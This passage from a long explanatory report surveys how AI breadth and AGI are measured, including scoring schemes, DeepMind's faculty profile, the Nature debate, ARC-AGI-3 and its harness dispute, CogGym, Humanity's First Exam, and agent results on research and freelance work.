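| Vision | 100 | 80 |
| Speed | 100 | 80 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 80 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** |
| **At least 70 on every ability?** | **No** | **Yes** |

The two systems have the same average, but only System B could do a job that requires remembering instructions from earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

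Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a single number that penalises gaps. The generalised mean of *n* scores s₁ to sₙ is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the scores together and take the *n*th root), and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. In Fourati's figures, GPT-5's score falls from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

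The 24% is less reliable than it looks. A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so a single zero should make GPT-5's mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with one millionth of a perfect score, which keeps the formula from breaking down. Using one thousandth would have given about 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. But the share of puzzles solved and the score on this index are measured in different units, so the match is weak support for the 24%.

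Requiring a system to pass on every ability avoids the arithmetic of combining scores, but it hides progress, such as an improvement from 0 to 69 on an ability with a pass mark of 70. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If errors were independent, a system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Finally, someone has to decide which abilities are essential, which reopens the old argument about definitions.

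### Memory since GPT-5

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but its scores are still used. On the definition's official site, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but for no 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its machine scores from the 2025 table. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in a good harness, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Todd listed learning from more than about a week of experience among the things AI still did worse than almost all humans.

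The clearest change since then is in what systems retain while they work on a task. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, when the test software discarded its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% when the software kept it. This large gain comes from memory within a task. Saving the model's reasoning does not solve the harder problem of continual learning, in which a model builds up skills over weeks and keeps them.

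A 2026 system that saves notes would probably earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed. If the software around the model writes down a grocery list on Monday and gives it back to the model on Tuesday, the system passes the test of recalling the list. Whether it should get the points depends on what is being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to call the notes another contortion, since they have in mind something like an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They concede the awkward consequence that a system would count as more intelligent even if only the software around the model had improved.

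Testing the whole system seems the better way to assess breadth, because an employer wants to know whether an assistant will remember a formatting standard, wherever the memory is stored. But notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning, such as the skill a person gains from a year of violin practice.

### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework of ten cognitive faculties. They object that earlier tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out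 speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it separately.

The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. The AI system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them and cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results.
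2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish all ten figures as a profile with the uncertainty in each.

The profile is a set of percentiles, so human level can be measured against the human sample. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample and would probably do well in many real situations. They add that a system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle in some situations.

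Being above the median at everything is a demanding standard even for people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would. So a system could fall short of this standard and still have as broad a range as most of the people in the sample. A score near zero would still count against it, because hardly any healthy adult would have one.

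The published profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and they note that many good existing benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them. When they announced the framework, they added executive functions to the list and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The gaps affect half of the faculties, including learning, which is central to several definitions of AGI. High scores on the benchmarks available in early 2026 were therefore evidence about only part of the range of human abilities.

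### The argument that AI already has general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. This is a bolder conclusion, and they reach it without using a battery of tests. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

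Their reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. Nobody can inspect a colleague's intelligence directly. We see someone hold a conversation, solve new problems and give sensible advice, and general intelligence explains all this better than a long list of coincidences would. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines in the same way. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

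- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They held that the best models had already reached the expert level. For the Turing-test level, Johnson cites an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Their conclusion doesn't require models to reach the superhuman level, since few people would reach it either.

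Much of the article argues that some requirements for general intelligence are unfair. It argues that a model can make things up and still qualify, since people also have false memories and biases. It also rejects the requirements that a system master everything, which no person does, and that it have a body. Its example for the last point is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

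The Hawking example shows that someone can be highly intelligent while hardly able to move. The argument also requires that a system can have human breadth while being poor at spatial reasoning, which was one of GPT-5's weak points. The example does not show this, because Hawking could see and hear, and had grown up walking about in the world.

Amnesia is a better example for Chen and colleagues' argument. Some patients with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories of new events but still score normally on intelligence tests, and nobody would say they lack general intelligence. A score of zero for memory storage is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' conclusion. But these patients need help with much of daily life and cannot do most jobs. A mind can therefore have general intelligence in the sense Chen and colleagues defend and still lack the full range of human abilities.

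### Replies, and the Riemann hypothesis

*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a reply later published in *Nature*, objects that AI systems may score well on tests of behaviour through pattern matching instead of real cognition. A related complaint is that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because human intelligence is a natural phenomenon we are still trying to explain, whereas engineers built language models to predict text and know that they work this way.

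Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to establish what it learned, though. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The pattern-matching objection is stronger when paired with a prediction, usually that a system that only recombines its training data must fail on really new problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has since tested that prediction. Anthropic's model Claude could not have memorised a proof, because the problem had been open since 1859. Claude may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and recombination that can settle the field's most famous open problem is no longer much of a limitation. The proof also belongs in the superhuman tier by any reasonable reading, even if a person shares the credit. In their February article, Chen and colleagues claimed only the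 two lower tiers.

The proof adds much less evidence of breadth, since GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one, while few such checks exist for tasks like comforting a friend or running a school.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, questions whether the debate is about a single thing. It objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to the label AGI, and it treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, which would mean that the question has no single answer. The objection to the label seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer profiles. With a profile, people can agree that a system is excellent at proofs and poor at remembering last week without having to agree on whether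 it is intelligent. Some of the doubts about Chen and colleagues' article on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports concerned embodiment and lived experience, which neither a profile nor a proof addresses.

### Which tests GPT-6 Astra has taken

After OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's record with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and several of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra.

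| Proposed test | What it requires | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Conversation like a person's | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers cannot account for | Earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar environments | 99.9% with its reasoning kept between moves, 62.7% without |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
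| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | Needs a robot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | No score on the official site |

The clearest success is on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. Even so, the organisation that runs the test warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Clear failures are hard to identify, mainly because few of these tests had a pass mark. Nobody said in advance what score on Humanity's Last Exam would count as general intelligence, and 57.2% of its expert questions across many subjects is far more than any one person could answer unaided.

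Two of the rows depend on older models. Astra is unlikely to be worse at conversation than GPT-4.5, but the Imitation Game is inexpensive to run, and running it again would be better. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That test is relevant only if human-level breadth includes physical skills.

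A test by Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage does have a threshold. They specified that completing at least eight of its ten very different tasks would provide strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these criteria in his response to Nvidia's announcement. On the day of Astra's release, he had called the model a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

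### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Repeating a string of digits tests working memory in people because it is hard for them, and because those who can repeat longer strings also tend to do better at other tasks that involve holding things in mind. A language model has the digits in its input and can repeat hundreds of them, so a high score on the same test, scored the same way, is very little evidence of how well it would follow a complicated argument.

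*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises two problems with using human tests on AI. Psychologists calibrated the tests on people, often English-speaking adults, and a model does not belong to that population. The ability being tested may also differ in a model, because the human version developed in creatures with bodies and social lives. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that in rich countries an IQ test often predicts how people will do at school and work. AI abilities do not group together the way human abilities do, so the same score may predict something different for an AI system, or nothing at all.

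Personality questionnaires are an example of this failure. Before psychologists compare two groups, they require measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same level of a trait in both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that appear in people. Yet the usual check of whether answers are consistent with one another sometimes gave good results. Ability tests are less vulnerable because their questions have right answers, so a tendency to agree does not raise a model's score. But the example shows that a test can produce consistent scores without measuring what it is named after.

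Researchers have also looked for a general factor among AI models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that their abilities were interrelated, much as people's are. This pattern resembles *g*, but it may reflect only that bigger training runs improve nearly everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same study for a strong correlation between abilities and the amount of computation used in pretraining. The common factor also ranks models only against other models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that a factor in a statistical model is not a mechanism inside the system, and that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each.

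*When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes three uses of a score, which helps in interpreting the AGI tests. A score can describe what happened. For instance, GPT-5 could not recall yesterday's conversation, and this is true whatever memory amounts to in a machine. Treating the score as a measure of an underlying ability takes more evidence, and using it as a predictor takes successful predictions about tasks outside the test. Burnell and colleagues, for example, hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. Evaluators could check this by using a system's profile to list the tasks it should fail before anyone tries them.

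## Experiments that give people and AI systems the same tasks

Tests designed for people can give misleading results when AI systems take them, so some researchers give people and AI systems the same tasks under matched conditions and compare the results. Two large projects did this in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 compares how many moves people and AI systems need to master an unfamiliar game, and CogGym compares their answers in psychology experiments. A third project, Humanity's First Exam, tests whether models can correctly answer questions that people find easy every time they are asked.

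### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The games follow his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things and watching what happens. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

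*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the designers tried to avoid testing acquired knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic notions, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. To rule out luck, the designers required that a program pressing controls at random for a million moves fail every level after the first.

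Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are private, half for testing commercial models and half for a prize competition. The private games are harder and mostly work in ways the public games do not, which makes it difficult to train for them.

The human players were members of the public who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, but the technical paper reports 486, across 414 candidate games.

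ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people, usually out of about ten, solved each one. Games that fewer than two people solved went back to their designers. The typical player did much worse. Across the public games, which are the easier ones, players won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two of 14 finished another.

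### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few moves they used. The baseline was originally the second-best player, with the best left out as a possible outlier, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It did so because at least one level required an early choice that players had no way to judge, and a wrong guess could put the lowest move count out of reach. A strict baseline therefore lowered the scores of everyone who guessed wrong. The switch and a related change to the score cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

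An AI system's score for a level is the baseline number of moves divided by the system's own number, squared. A system that needs twice as many moves as the median player therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels and the system never finishes the last:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline (moves) | AI system (moves) | Level score |
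|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |

The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with weights totaling 15, which comes to 31.7%. Playing the first four levels perfectly would have given 66.7%, the most ARC Prize allows a system that misses the last of five levels. A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

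In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between people's 100% and AI's early scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to get the result. The criticism is partly right, because the median player scores 100% by definition, however hard the game, and people who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline. But this cannot explain why AI systems scored so low. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline number of moves, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A system that scores below 1% must therefore have left most levels unfinished.

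The score also counts only moves. A system can compute for any length of time between them without lowering its score, and the enormous quantity of text it learned from beforehand is not counted either. Chollet's formula does count earlier experience. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn a new game from little contact with that game, which is narrower than being an efficient learner overall.

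### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

Two models released soon afterwards did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts to find out why. The models usually noticed what a control did but failed to build a strategy from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did, then applied the theory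 to the second level and got stuck.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, and the grid format may be part of the reason. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a set of text games about discovering rules, also describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer moves than the model. Some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the copies were not exact and may have been easier. Even so, the model was evidently able to discover hidden rules when it did not have to deal with a grid.

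Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the better harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Once a model understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

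### The dispute about the harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model the current state of the game and whatever notes it chose to write for itself, but not its earlier reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which restores that reasoning and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Astra took the test at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers:

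| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's performance more than reasoning effort did. Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize originally objected to reporting official scores with any harness beyond a bare minimum, because a designer who knows the games can build a strategy into the software. The score then partly measures the designer's intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it.

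OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness had the opposite fault. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model, whereas ARC Prize's was deliberately generic. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that common settings keep comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model it tests this way.

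The right harness depends on the comparison. To measure progress from one model to the next, the harness should stay the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6's score.

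The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. The players in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and the adapter restores the model's own reasoning without adding any advice about the games. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs, while the people had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and a program to predict where the guards would walk.

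People also cost much less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. People failed more often, but at their success rate on the public games, each solved game would still cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost.

### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims effective parity with people on this benchmark. ARC Prize agrees about efficiency but does not accept that Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and the benchmark's games cover a small part of that. Their rules never change at random, every level has a definite goal, and everything happens on a small grid, whereas real work often has none of these features.

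This is consistent with what ARC Prize said when it launched the test, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. A suspicious reader could still think it has changed its standard, because it had cited the earlier gap between people and machines as proof that AGI did not exist. Both claims can hold, because a system that cannot learn games people can learn lacks an ability that people have, and a system that can learn them may still lack others.

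Practice on many similar games could have raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without making it better at learning in general. ARC Prize suspects that companies trained earlier models on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the previous versions of the test. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzles' colours although nobody had told it the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 reduce the risk that practice inflates scores but cannot remove it, because they share the grid, controls and level structure of the public ones.

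### Equal scores by different routes

Two players can finish a game in the same number of moves but think about it differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful attempts by 64 people with records of AI agents playing the same games.

People often succeeded with rough descriptions of how things in the game behaved. One player noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lure it away, without working out how far behind it moved. An AI agent playing the same game recorded five exact coordinates for a patrolling enemy and calculated that its round trip took eight moves. Rough descriptions like the human player's appeared in 50.0% of successful human attempts and 14.3% of successful AI attempts. When people acted to gain information, 40.6% of those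 actions were exploration with no particular hypothesis, compared with 10.7% for the AI agents.

These differences are probably real but smaller than they look. People mention only some of their thoughts, whereas AI agents write theirs out in notes and code. More than a third of the agents' information-seeking also mixed several purposes, so some exploration without a hypothesis may have been classed as mixed. The two groups were otherwise alike, with both testing hypotheses about half the time and drawing analogies with games they knew in about a quarter of their attempts.

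Liu and colleagues compare behaviour, meaning whether a machine does a task the way people do, while ARC-AGI-3 scores performance, meaning whether it does the task as well as people do. A machine can match people on one without the other. Chess programs play better than any person but don't play much like people, and a program that copied a beginner's mistakes would match human behaviour but lose most of its games.

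### Do models answer as people do?

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments test common-sense judgments, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident, what a character in a story wants, or how a set of objects will move. Some use only text, and others use images or video. Many have no right answer, so Wu and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of the original participants.

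Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and a model's. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose people read four stories and give the main character average blame ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model that answers 20, 60, 40 and 80 has an R² of 0.64 because it swaps the middle two ratings. A model that answers 10, 20, 30 and 40 has an R² of 1, although its ratings are half as high as people's, because R² ignores differences of scale.

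| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Image | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The last column gives an estimate of how well people agree with each other. Wu and colleagues split the participants in an experiment into two random halves, compared the halves' averages, and adjusted the result upwards because each half is smaller than the full group. They also had 521 new people repeat 15 of the experiments. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a tougher standard of human agreement because the two groups of people and the two occasions may differ. The gap between people and the model is smaller by this standard but still clear.

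A second measure, on which 0 is a perfect match, compares the whole spread of answers, so it also detects differences in scale. The best models scored 0.10 on text, 0.15 on images and 0.25 on video, while two halves of the human participants differed by 0.05 to 0.07.

Wu and colleagues checked whether models differ from people because they reason better, using the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. The results give no sign of this, though 11 experiments are too few to settle the matter. People were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them.

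Most definitions of AGI are about performance, so a low R² does not in itself show a gap in a model's breadth. In an experiment on a common reasoning error, a model that never made the error would get a low R² because its answers were right. A low R² matters more for questions about blame or about what a speaker meant. A manager settling a dispute, or a writer choosing a tactful phrase, has to know how other people will see the matter, and a model whose judgments differ from everyone else's may do these jobs badly. CogGym gives only indirect evidence about this ability, because its main measure uses the model's own judgments, not its predictions of other people's.

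CogGym covers many topics but only one form of task, in which the participant sees something and answers. It has no conversations, no repeated games with a partner and no tasks in which one answer affects the next question.

### Easy questions, every time

Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 questions that people find easy, covering 20 basic capabilities. One example, from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to list the colours of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign. The exam tests whether a model can answer such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. It has no comparison group as elaborate as those of ARC-AGI-3 and CogGym.

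Small error rates add up under this standard. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. At that accuracy, an assistant that handles a hundred simple requests a day would make about three mistakes a day, and its user could not know which answers were wrong.

Google reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its launch. To keep the exam up to date, Google has asked the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions will make errors look more common than they are in ordinary use.

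People also make mistakes when they answer hundreds of simple questions, so judging fairly whether an AI system is at human level would require measuring how consistently people answer the same variants. The exam is better at finding gaps in a system's abilities than at measuring their size. But a claim of human breadth needs this kind of search, because one real gap in something nearly everyone can do counts against it.

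### Where the results conflict

The results from ARC-AGI-3 and CogGym seem to conflict on vision. Astra mastered games that people play by eye, but in CogGym the models' answers resembled people's least when the experiments used video. One likely reason is that the games hardly test a model's vision. In OpenAI's account of its own runs, the model receives each frame as text that gives the colour of every square, so it never has to pick an object out of a cluttered photograph. CogGym's videos, and questions like the one about the neon sign in Humanity's First Exam, do require a model to interpret images.

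The pace of progress is harder to reconcile. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to almost perfect in six months, while resemblance to human judgment in CogGym rose slowly over two years. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. That would explain both results, since a game registers every win automatically, while no program can check how much blame someone deserves. But the newest model tested in CogGym dates from April 2026, when every leading model still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. CogGym has not yet been run on models of Astra's generation, so the slow trend may be due more to when the experiments took place than to anything about common sense.

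## Results from paid work and from robots

Games and psychology experiments take minutes, and the experimenter sets the task beforehand. Paid work takes longer, often starts from a vague request, and has a customer who may reject the result. Companies now use AI agents for such work. These are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Several organisations have measured how often agents succeed. There are fewer measurements for physical work, for which a machine also needs a body.

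### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. In October 2026 they finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The average hides a wide spread, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) fills in with further figures from the same report:

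| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success from the records of each session and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI has since revised its method, so the September and November figures are not directly comparable.

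OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the models get better, but overstates it if they have learned which tasks agents can't do and keep those for themselves. Sorting the tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

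People still decide what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote in the months before the September report. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent can evidently be more useful to a researcher than an extra colleague, even while it fails at half of the tasks that would take the colleague an afternoon.

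### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, with more than 6,000 hours of professional work in total, or about 25 hours per project on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those of the paid professional who did the job. The agent passes if its work is at least as good, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which co-created the index.

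When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the gain is not due to the models alone. These results do not include Astra, which came out later.

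Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons. The tasks are shorter than those in the Remote Labor Index and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of that index's freelance projects depend on judging how a design looks or a recording sounds. GDPval's nursing tasks are desk work, such as writing a report, and don't include caring for patients on a ward.

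In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to accompany greater usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. AI systems don't have to find out what a client wants or adapt when the client changes the brief halfway through.

Astra has results on two newer tests of office work. One is OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer as an office worker would. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 simulated minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. In the original OSWorld, from 2024, a script checked the files and settings after the agent had finished. This makes marking reliable but limits the tasks to those with results a script can recognise. People who tried the original tasks also scored about 72%,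 but that score can't be used to judge how Astra compares with people on the new tasks.

Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications, owns AutomationBench and ran the test itself. Astra scored 41.4% at maximum effort and was the first model above 40%, according to the announcement reposted in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. A group at the University of California, Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam with more than 300 experts, and it covers long workflows from many professions. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* describes results from before Astra's release, in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks and many models passed none of the hardest ones.

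### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by timing people on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that one can write as

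p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

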